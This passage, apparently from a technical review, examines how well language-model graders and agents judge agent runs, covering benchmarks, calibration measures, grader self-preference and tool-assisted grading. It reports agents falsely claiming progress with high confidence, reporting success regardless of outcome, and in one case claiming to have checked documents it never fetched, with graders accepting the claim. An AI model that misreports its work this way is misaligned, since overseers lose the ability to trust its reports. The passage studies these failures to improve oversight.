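| SeekJudge, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| Shang and colleagues' method, Qwen3.6-27B | 30.9% | 57.0% | 40.1% |
| SeekJudge's own 9B model | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0% |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5 mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5% |

The highest F1 in Shang and colleagues' comparison is 40.1%, but the comparison omits the 45.7% that Wan and colleagues had reported in July for a pair of larger models. Even that pair misses more than half the errors, and its plain accuracy is about the same as that of a grader that never reports an error.

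On CUARewardBench, 85% of the "bad" verdicts from Shang and colleagues' method were correct, compared with 31% on CUAStepBench. The difference is mostly because errors are rarer on CUAStepBench, where they make up 9% of steps. If the method made mistakes at the same rates as on CUARewardBench, 38% of its "bad" verdicts on CUAStepBench would be correct. The remaining gap may come partly from the choice of tasks, because Wan and colleagues kept only those whose outcome was hard for their own grader to determine.

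OSWorld-Pro, from September 2026, is the newest and largest collection of labels for desktop tasks. Wang and colleagues gathered over 67,000 human step annotations for it across more than 2,800 subgoals. They reported near-human grading of completion, which is probably easier to judge than which step went wrong.

### Does accuracy fall as runs get longer?

Every grader did worse on the longest quarter of the runs in each part of AgentProcessBench. Step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points, and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell much less with reasoning than without it.

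First-error accuracy would fall in longer runs even if the grader judged each step equally well, because it must also get every step before the error right. If a grader judges each step correctly with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, it correctly locates a first error at step 5 in 77% of runs, but one at step 15 in only 46%. The fall in step accuracy is therefore better evidence that length itself makes grading harder.

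Plan-RewardBench gives a less clear answer. It has 1,171 pairs of runs, and guessing would be right half the time. A panel of language models chose the better run in each pair. Two people checked 291 pairs and agreed with each other well, with kappas between 0.71 and 0.86. The best grader, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% accuracy across seven groups of tasks. Wang, Hu and colleagues report that accuracy is stable below about 4,000 tokens (units of text roughly the size of a short word) and drops sharply above 32,000, where several graders do worse than guessing. But the longest single run has fewer than 30,000 tokens. Only prompts with two unusually long runs can exceed 32,000, so this result must come from few pairs.

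Their breakdown by number of turns shows no steady decline.

| Turns in the run | General language models | Reward models that output one number |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

General language models did better on the longest runs than on the shortest, but the kind of task also differs between the rows. Many of the shortest runs come from tasks in which no tool is useful, and on these tasks graders often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that simply answered. Graders also tended to give credit for retrying a failed call without changing anything, and for completing a plan that the user had since revised. These mistakes depend more on what happens in a run than on its length.

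A more controlled experiment by Wan and colleagues tests the effects of length and content separately. They gave a grader the one screenshot that decides whether a run succeeded, along with other images. Adding more screenshots from the same run lowered the grader's F1, but adding the same amount of meaningless noise did not. The difficulty therefore seems to come from images that resemble the decisive one. Their own grader reads a text summary of the run and requests one screenshot at a time when it needs a detail. With the larger pair of models, adding these requests raised F1 for finding wrong steps from 38.7% to 45.7%.

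Dividing a run into parts also helps if each part matches a subgoal. On CUARewardBench, Shang and colleagues got 81.2% with this division, compared with 75.4% when they treated the whole run as one group and 73.4% when they cut it into fixed windows of five screenshots. A fixed window can separate an action from the later step that shows whether it was right. All the runs in that benchmark have fewer than 25 steps, so the best way to divide a run of several hundred steps may be different.

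## How well do agents judge their own progress?

An agent that scores its own run has access to the reasoning behind each action. But the misunderstanding that led to a wrong action can also lead the agent to judge that action a success. Researchers therefore often have the agent state how confident it is in each judgement. If the agent tends to be less confident when its judgement is wrong, a program can withhold the reward when confidence is low or send the judgement to a person to check.

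### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. Of all the forecasts that give an 80% chance, about 80% should come true. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. A program sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ *p*(*b*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|,

where *p*(*b*) is the share of forecasts in bin *b*, acc(*b*) is the share of those that came true, and conf(*b*) is their average.

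The Brier score is the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The expected score is lowest when *q* equals the true probability *p*, so exaggerating never improves it. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, and always forecasting the base rate *p* gives *p*(1 − *p*).

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how often a success has a higher forecast than a failure, counting ties as half. Guessing at random gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so raising or lowering them all without changing that order leaves it the same.

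Suppose an agent attempts the key-and-door task ten times and succeeds three times. The table compares three graders.

| Grader | Forecast for each success | Forecast for each failure | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Always the base rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Cautious | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The overconfident grader ranks every success above every failure, so a program that keeps the highest-scoring run always keeps a successful one. But a program that accepts every run above 0.8 accepts all ten. The base-rate grader has a perfect ECE, although its forecasts contain no information about any particular run.

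These measures apply both to judgements of the present state and to forecasts of the outcome. If the present state is fully visible, an ideal judge would make errors only in the forecasts.

### What the agent has finished so far

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected both kinds of judgement from the same runs. The agents worked in simulated furnished rooms. Of the 100 test tasks, 15 were simple bodily actions such as waving, 25 involved finding a place or object, 25 involved handling one object, and 35 combined several goals. Eight models each attempted every task once, which gave 800 runs.

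In each round, the agent received an image from its own viewpoint, a text list of visible objects and their states, and a history that included its earlier reports. It listed the requirements it had already met and classified the latest step as progress, no change or regression. It also forecast which requirements it would have met by the end, and gave a confidence for each answer. The agent made another forecast before the first action and reviewed the run after the last one. A program read the correct answers from the simulator. A list of requirements counted as correct only if it matched the correct list exactly.

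The reference also tracks prerequisites, but only while they matter. If the task is to put a key on a table, dropping the key on the way counts as a regression. Once the key is on the table, the program stops checking whether the agent holds it. The simple key-and-door score lacks this rule, so it penalises an agent for dropping a key it no longer needs.

The simulator sometimes interfered with the agent's actions to create setbacks. It could make a door unresponsive, stop a walk early, knock an object out of the agent's hand or turn the lights back on. The agent got no error message and had to notice the change in its next observation. Runs had an average of 0.92 disturbances, and 49% had none.

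The table shows results for seven of the eight models. AUROC here measures whether confidence is higher for correct reports than for incorrect ones. "Within" is the average over single runs.

| Model | Requirements met: accuracy | ECE | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, within | Latest step: AUROC, pooled | AUROC, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 89.8% | 4.6% | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
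| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.9% | 7.0% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.2% | 8.8% | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.6% | 16.0% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 76.4% | 9.0% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.0% | 11.6% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.0% | 22.8% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

DeepSeek resembles the overconfident grader in the example. It has the largest calibration error in the table, but its confidence is a good guide to which of its reports are wrong. Gemini is right more often than DeepSeek, but its confidence does little to distinguish its correct reports from its wrong ones. Every model's confidence is less informative for reports on the latest step than for reports on the list of requirements.

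Some of the accuracy is easy to achieve, because an agent that reports nothing finished early in a run is usually right. Later, the agent has to separate finished requirements from unfinished ones, and all eight models became too optimistic. In the last third of the run, they overstated the share of requirements met by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Gemini's average confidence stayed between 96% and 97% throughout. The other models' confidence fell, but by less than their accuracy. The agent's own reports in the history may contribute to this pattern, because a requirement wrongly reported as met can stay on the list.

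*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents judge the present state with less help. Its simulated household robot returns only images, with no list of object states or sign of whether an action worked. At set points, agents answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether the bowl was now in the cabinet or which requirement was still open. The ten models answered between 38.6% and 67.8% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the simulator, while people answered about 97% correctly. The questions had two to four options, so guessing would be right between a quarter and half of the time. The study didn't measure the models' confidence.

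Poor judgement of the present state seems to be one reason these agents fail. Depending on the model, 30% to 55% of failed runs ended because the agent stopped too early. When the program told agents whether their last action had worked, success rates rose by 6.8 to 12.4 points, but telling them the true state of every visible object raised them by only 2.1 to 3.6 points. *ScopeAct* (2026) reports a similar problem on phone tasks. Of 254 runs that ended because the agent had worked through its list of subgoals, 77.2% had solved the task. With a review step that could also give it more work to do, the agent solved 98.8% of the same tasks.

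Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) report underconfidence instead. In *Agent-BRACE*, they trained an agent for text games to keep a list of claims about the current state, each with a label from "confirmed" down to "unknown". Another language model judged which claims were true. The Brier score fell from 0.40 at the start of a run to 0.28 by step 14. The paper describes 0.28 as well below the 0.25 that random guessing would get, but 0.28 is higher.

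Part of the problem is the conversion from labels to numbers, which treated "unknown" as a probability of 0, or certainty that the claim is false. Early on, 68% of claims labeled "unknown" were true, so their average Brier score was 0.68. If "unknown" meant 0.5, the same claims would have scored 0.25. Claims labeled "confirmed", at the top of the scale, were true at least 95% of the time.

### Mistaking a step for progress

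A step-by-step reward depends on the model's verdict on the latest step. The models in EmbodiedMonitor recognised real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed. Their reports of progress were less accurate than their reports of no change, but the models were not correspondingly less confident in them. The expected calibration error (ECE) for these verdicts ranged from 5.6% for Terra to 30.3% for DeepSeek.

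Yang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol sort the false reports of progress by cause. Sol was one of the models tested, so it also sorted its own mistakes. The main causes differed between models. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 71.3% of the false reports by GPT-6 Luna, the eighth model, and 66.7% of those by DeepSeek. In one run, the agent had to wash its face and then eat bread. It picked up an eggplant and ate it, reporting progress with 99% and then 96% confidence.

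More than half of Terra's false reports (53.6%) came from steps that involved the right object but did not meet the task's conditions. For example, one agent had to close the door before sitting down, but it sat down with the door open and reported progress with 99% confidence. In other cases, agents gave themselves credit for conditions that were already met. One agent moved closer to a seat that was already within the required distance.

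The last cause was counting preparation or exploration, such as opening a cabinet to look for bread, as progress. Whether this is a mistake depends on how progress is defined. Yang and colleagues' program counts a step as progress only if it meets a new condition, but AgentProcessBench's annotators labelled a step helpful if it ruled out a possibility.

Agents also frequently missed regressions. In one run, a disturbance made the agent drop the bread. The agent saw its empty hand and concluded with 88% confidence that it had eaten, although its hunger level had not changed and the bread lay in view. In another, DeepSeek correctly reported progress when it picked up a mop but reported no change when the mop fell, both times with 99% confidence. If these reports had determined the rewards, the agents would have earned two rewards for the eggplant and lost nothing when the mop fell.

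### How one wrong judgement affects the forecast

Forecasts of the final outcome were less accurate than judgements of the present state. Terra's forecasts during the run were exactly right 65.5% of the time, Sol's 57.9%, and those of Sonnet, MiMo, Gemini and DeepSeek between 41% and 45%. Forecast errors also changed in the opposite direction to errors about the present state. Agents generally began by expecting almost complete success, then lowered their estimates towards the true result. After the run, they still overestimated how much they had done.

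Agents revised their forecast in only 12.5% of consecutive reports, although these revisions raised average accuracy by 36.4 to 58.7 points, depending on the model. In most of the other cases, they continued to predict that they would meet every requirement.

Forecasts tended to get worse when an agent falsely reported progress. When an agent made such a report and revised its forecast at the same time, its estimate of final completion rose by 30.6 points on average, and forecast accuracy fell by 27.3 points. When the agent kept the same forecast, its confidence in it rose, but by less than after real progress. These are correlations, so the false report may not have caused the change. A single misreading of the scene could have produced both errors.

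Confidence fell when the simulator returned an explicit error message. This fits an explanation for overconfidence in office work proposed by Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*. They gave coding agents tasks in a business management system, and the agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. The proposed explanation is that breaking a business rule, unlike writing faulty code, usually produces no error message. In one task, the agent had to order only from American vendors, but it looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the vendors' names instead of checking addresses. The code ran without an error, so nothing in the output pointed to the mistake. Ivanov and colleagues did not test this explanation by varying the feedback.

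### Forecasts before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured forecasts on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose solutions change about four files on average. The forecaster was a copy of the agent's model with a fresh context. Before the agent started, the forecaster could read the task and the code but could not run anything. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, it read the run so far. After the agent finished, it reviewed the final patch. In a variant of this review, the prompt instructed it to look for bugs before forecasting.

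The percentages in brackets are the true success rates.

| Model | Measure | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Average forecast | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Average forecast | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
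| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Average forecast | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |
| | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The overconfidence is large enough to be clear from 100 tasks, and it also appeared when a model judged another model's patches. The published Brier scores, for forecasts made before and after the work, were all between 0.26 and 0.78, which is worse than the 0.25 a program would score by always answering 50%.

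For all three models, forecasts made before the work had a higher AUROC than those made in the ordinary review afterwards, although the later forecaster had seen the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, a forecaster gave 45% before the work because the solution depended on a setting name that it could not look up. A second forecaster gave 82% after reading a tidy patch, but the patch failed. The evidence for a general pattern is weak, however. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, chance could easily explain the differences.

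Forecasts fell during the work, but this doesn't seem to reflect a growing awareness of trouble, because the average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more in successful runs (by 46 points) than in failed ones (by 38). For GPT-5.2-Codex, the ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checks, but only because the average forecast moved closer to the true success rate. Its AUROC was 0.53 at both checks. Gemini is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

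### Does looking for bugs add information?

The bug-finding prompt lowered the average forecast of all three models. It might lower a model's forecasts for every patch by about the same amount, whether or not the model finds a defect. Or it might lead the model to find real defects, which are more likely in patches that fail. Forecasts for those patches would then fall further, and the ranking of patches would improve.

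The prompt to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by about the same amount on patches that passed (11 points) as on patches that failed (12 points). It lowered the other two models' forecasts more on failing patches than on passing ones, by 16 points versus 8 for Claude and 18 versus 5 for Gemini. One patch that failed was meant to make a book identifier available in a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer thought the one-line change was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of passing. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that another function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

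This comparison shows where the forecasts fell but does not explain why GPT-5.2-Codex gained no information from the search. The other two models may not have gained any either, because chance could explain why their forecasts fell more on failing patches (*p* = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini). The search more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

Combining the forecasts from before and after the work again shows that better ranking can come with worse calibration. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the higher of the two forecasts gave the best AUROC of any method, 0.68, but an ECE of 0.44. Taking the lower one reduced the ECE to 0.32 but also lowered the AUROC to 0.57.

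### What recalibration can repair

If an agent's confidence is too high in a regular way, a program can correct it without changing the agent. Yang and colleagues replaced each confidence *q* with

σ(*a* × logit(*q*) + *b*),

where logit(*q*) = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), and σ is the inverse function, which turns the result back into a probability. They fitted *a* and *b* to some of the tasks and tested the formula on the others. Because *a* cannot be negative, the formula never reverses the order of two reports.

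Recalibration reduced the average ECE for every model and every type of report. For reports of the requirements met, DeepSeek's ECE fell from 22.8% to 6.5%, and Terra's, already low, fell from 4.6% to 4.1%. For Gemini's verdicts on the latest step, ECE fell from 20.4% to 0.03%, but all the corrected values were in one bin, close to Gemini's average accuracy. Like the base-rate grader in the example, Gemini was now almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence was no more useful for identifying wrong verdicts.

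A similar correction reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary patch reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The correction would not change the reviews' AUROC of 0.58. Recalibration also doesn't change an agent's judgements, so an agent that wrongly reports the bread as eaten would still do so, but with less confidence.

### Training an agent to forecast

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to improve the forecasts through training. At every step, an agent based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B stated its chance *c* of completing the task. Its reward included 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. This term is 1 minus the Brier score, so the agent maximizes the term's expected value by stating its actual estimate.

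In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, four versions of the training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara points out that most of this improvement came from learning the base rate. About 20% of runs succeeded, but failed runs lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. Always forecasting 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054.

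The ranking also improved. Over the first three steps of each run, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The comparison has to focus on early steps because late steps occur mostly in failed runs, so a program that only lowered its forecast as the run went on did at least as well over all steps as every trained agent.

The agent had mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, training brought no clear gain: AUROC was 0.61 before it and between 0.59 and 0.66 after. Such forecasts can help people decide which tasks to hand to a person, but not which of several attempts to keep. In TextWorld, another text game, the forecasts improved at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, but only in the first few steps.

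### Confidence without a stated number

A program can also estimate confidence without asking the agent for a number. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared three approaches, using finished runs by five models on 478 tasks that required several tool calls. The first uses the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its actions. The second asks the model to assess its own run, and uses either the confidence it states or the probability it gives to the word "True". The third runs the agent three more times and measures how well the runs agree.

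How well action probabilities distinguished successful runs from failed ones depended heavily on the formula used to combine them across steps. When Qwen3.5-9B handled telephone customer support, averaging the probabilities over all actions gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first action gave 0.23. In 91 of the 240 combinations of model, dataset and formula, successful runs tended to have lower scores than failed ones.

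Self-assessment needs only one extra query and was often informative. On general tool-use tasks, the probability that the five models assigned to "True" had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85. On airline customer service, the same measure ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Success rates don't explain this range, since Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks but had AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.66.

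Agreement between runs was often the strongest signal of success. One version of this measure compares which tools the agent used, and another has a separate language model judge whether two runs reached the same result. The second version had an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks. Agreement can be misleading when an agent usually fails, because it can fail in the same way each time, so that a rare success differs from the other runs. GPT-4o mini solved only 11% of the telephone support tasks, and the AUROC there was 0.34.

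With the best formula for each model and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.63 for action probabilities, 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.71 for agreement about which tools to use. These averages are optimistic because Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best formula after seeing the results. The differences between the averages are also small compared with the uncertainty in a single AUROC, typically about ±0.10.

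## What goes wrong when one language model grades another?

A language model can supply the score being tested or the reference it is checked against. When a model supplies the reference, its own mistakes can look like the grader's or hide them. Some benchmarks use models for both. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 516 runs, and a majority vote of six models supplied the labels for 27 of them. Versions of two of the six, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the graders.

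### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two graders that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts agree on 68% of them if their errors are independent, and on all of them if they make the same errors. Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it shows that one of the graders is wrong. If two graders disagree in 32% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 32%.

Kaddour and colleagues found an extreme case of shared error when three models forecast their own success on programming tasks before starting work. All three forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these agreements were correct. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%, so nearly all the agreements must have been predictions of success. The models' actual success rates were between 22% and 35%, so an agreement probably counted as correct only if all three attempts succeeded.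 Most of the forecasts would still have been wrong if marked individually. When the prompt told the models to look for problems, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

Shared errors also limit what a panel of graders can add. If the errors of *k* graders have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much evidence as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39 for nine models, which makes them worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten models at 3.5, even when all ten agree, and reports that changing the model family or the style of prompt did not eliminate the shared errors.

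Those two studies used judgements of text, but the same problem appears with agents. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), six models graded sequences of tool calls. On hard tasks, combining their scores was no more accurate than using the best single grader. The graders' verdicts matched in 79.1% of cases when the prompt contained the correct answer and in 92.6% when it did not. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose without the answer, from 0.42 to 0.56, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Verma and colleagues attribute the rise to the prompt without the answer, which made full marks the default.

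### Own-model and family preference

A grader may favour its own work or that of related models. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having two models forecast whether patches would pass, on a sample of 25. The table shows each model's average forecasts.

| Grader | GPT-5.2-Codex's patches | Gemini 3 Pro's patches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% | 23 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% | 19 points |

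GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches above Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. Kaddour and colleagues report this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini. But GPT also solved more tasks over all 100 (35% versus 22%), so the quality of the patches could explain most of the apparent difference between the graders.

*K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on requests from scientists, uses a formula that removes both the quality of the work and the strictness of the grader:

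bias = (own − others, as the grader scores them) − (own − others, as its peers score them).

For the table, this formula gives 23 − 19 = 4 points for GPT and −19 + 23 = 4 points for Gemini. It turns the mixed result into a small preference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. With only two graders, the formula always gives both the same figure, so it can't show which one is biased.

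Two of the three graders in *K-Bench* also took part as agents. Grok 4.5's bias towards its own runs was a negligible 0.11 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.83, about twice the gap between the top two agents on the leaderboard. Sol was the strictest grader on the panel but was much less strict with its own runs. The formula treats the other graders' scores as correct, so if Sol rightly gave itself credit for merits the others missed, that would also count as bias. Half a point from a generous grader is also not equivalent to half a point from a strict one, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, favours comparing ranks.

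Human scores can replace the peers' opinion. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models and fitted each grader's scores with an equation of the form

score = *a* + *b* × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it comes from a relative).

*a* measures how generous the grader is, and *b* measures how closely it follows the human scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive values of γ, and the GPT and Claude families had positive values of λ. Llama 3 8B's γ was negative, mainly because it scored its own answers harshly for faithfulness to the source. The biases were around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but the differences between the best models were no larger than that. Human raters agreed only weakly after accounting for chance (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28). If their scores don't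 reflect some real differences in quality, those differences can appear as bias in the equation.

A crossed design can measure a grader's preference for its own model family without human scores. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had graders from four open model families compare answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 194 prompts. No grader scored its own answers, so any family preference was for related models. To separate this preference from answer quality, Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the grader. A simpler statistic, how much more a grader supports its own family than the other families, mostly measured quality. Across the four families, its correlation with the strength of the family's answers was 0.95.

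| Family | Support from its own grader | Support from the other three graders | Same-family lift, points | Obvious statistic, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi both favor their own family by 7.6 points, although the most obvious statistic makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi impartial. Familiarity may partly explain this preference. Text from a grader's own family was more predictable to the grader, and including predictability in the statistical model reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although this doesn't show that predictability causes the preference.

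Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma reversed itself on 78.8%. Random errors around a stable preference can't produce a rate above 50%, because a grader that picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time reverses itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. At least some of the graders must therefore have been choosing partly by position.

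Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise another objection to earlier measurements of self-preference. Those studies often took questions that the grader had answered wrongly and counted how often it still preferred its own answer to a better one. But a model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at grading it, and would then sometimes choose a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, measured how often the grader chose that one, and counted only the excess over this baseline as self-preference.

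Across 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, and only about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. On maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a 32.9% probability of voting for its own wrong answer, 4.7 points lower than its probability of voting for another model's wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the probability was 54.1%, which was 20 points higher than for another model's wrong answer. Averaging over models hides these differences because negative values offset positive ones. The baseline relies on the two wrong answers being about equally easy to recognise as wrong, although Roytburg and colleagues found similar results when they used only answers that were wrong in the same way.

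Some evidence suggests that models are especially lenient toward their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. They accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, and on average this gap was larger when the answer was wrong.

*PADMÉ* (2026) found no systematic self-preference when models graded agent runs. gpt-oss-120b graded its own runs 9.1 points more accurately than other runs, while a Nemotron model graded its own 15.7 points less accurately. But the 25 graders as a group were also more accurate on gpt-oss-120b's runs (74.9%) than on the Nemotron model's (65.1%). Differences of this size in how hard the runs are to grade would explain most of the first gap and about half of the second.

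### Evidence the grader never sees

A grader that reads only the agent's account can't tell whether the agent carried out a search or merely described one. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulated company with nine systems, including chat, email and an internal wiki. An agent had to find out whether a certain wiki page existed. It answered that the page had never been created and named other documents it claimed to have checked. The page did exist, and the log of tool calls shows that the agent never fetched it.

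Flynt gave two models the question and the agent's answer, without the log or the correct answer. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.9 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi even credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the wiki). A program that compared the log with a list of documents the agent should have checked scored the answer 0 and the search 0.27. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how the two models would have scored the run if they had seen the log. Lù and colleagues described a similar mistake, in which a web grader accepted an agent's claim to have applied a filter.

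The program detects only calls that the software records, so it misses any document that was already in the agent's prompt. It also drafts the list of required checks from an observed run, so a person has to review the list for anything that run didn't touch. The results also call for caution, because on two of the three types of question, the agent's answers scored lower when it could search the company's records than when it had no access to them (0.06 versus 0.22, and 0.36 versus 0.49). Either the agent used the records badly, or the answer scores partly reflect how the questions were phrased.

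Human reviewers can miss a grader's mistakes when they have only the information the grader had. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs using exactly the information the model graders had. This is a fair test of judgement, but if that information lacks a crucial fact, the experts and the models may reach the same wrong verdict.

### Graders that can inspect the environment

Shi and colleagues gave graders tools to inspect the outcome of each run. A program replayed the run to restore the final state of the files, database or office software, and the grader could then open files, run queries or take screenshots. For search tasks, the grader could browse the web. Across seven types of task, the tools raised average F1 from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The best grader without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.75, so a cheaper model with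 tools can match or beat a stronger one without them.

About half of the runs in the next table had succeeded, so a grader that always answers yes would have an F1 score between 0.62 and 0.67. These baselines follow from the published error rates, and the other figures are for DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Task | Always yes, F1 | F1 without tools | F1 with tools | Failed runs accepted without tools | Failed runs accepted with tools |
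|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 50% | 49% |
| Databases | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 70% | 57% |
| Presentations | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 11% | 11% |
| Text documents | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 39% | 28% |
| Spreadsheets | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 33% | 19% |

Giving the grader tools improved F1 on presentations and files because it confirmed more of the real successes, not because it caught more failures. With tools, the share of successful presentation runs it recognised rose from 46% to 79%. It still accepted about half of the failed file and database runs, which would be a serious fault in a reward.

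Graders with tools mostly went wrong by misreading what a tool returned or by reasoning badly from correct evidence. They rarely chose the wrong tool. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The grader found every duplicate and worked out the correct reading of the instruction, but accepted the run because the agent's reading was "defensible". In another, an agent had to fix a wrong layer size in a neural network but added an unrelated line instead. The grader analysed that line at length and never checked the layer.

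Allowing more rounds of inspection raised F1, but more reasoning effort did not reliably raise it. GPT-5 mini scored 0.72 with low reasoning effort, 0.76 with medium and 0.74 with high. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which tested graders partly on the AJ-Bench runs, also reports confirmation bias in graders of this kind.

### Does a rubric or the correct answer help?

Verma and colleagues ran the most detailed test of what to put in a grader's prompt. They generated 3,808 office tasks, each with a verified sequence of tool calls, and worded every task at three levels of difficulty. Five models proposed sequences. A program scored each sequence for choice of tools, arguments, order of calls and coverage of the request. The six graders scored each of these aspects 0, 0.5 or 1. Alignment is 100% minus the average gap between the grader's score and the program's.

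The table compares the effect of showing the correct sequence in two very different cases: easy tasks attempted by Llama 3.3 70B, and hard tasks attempted by the much weaker SmolLM3-3B.

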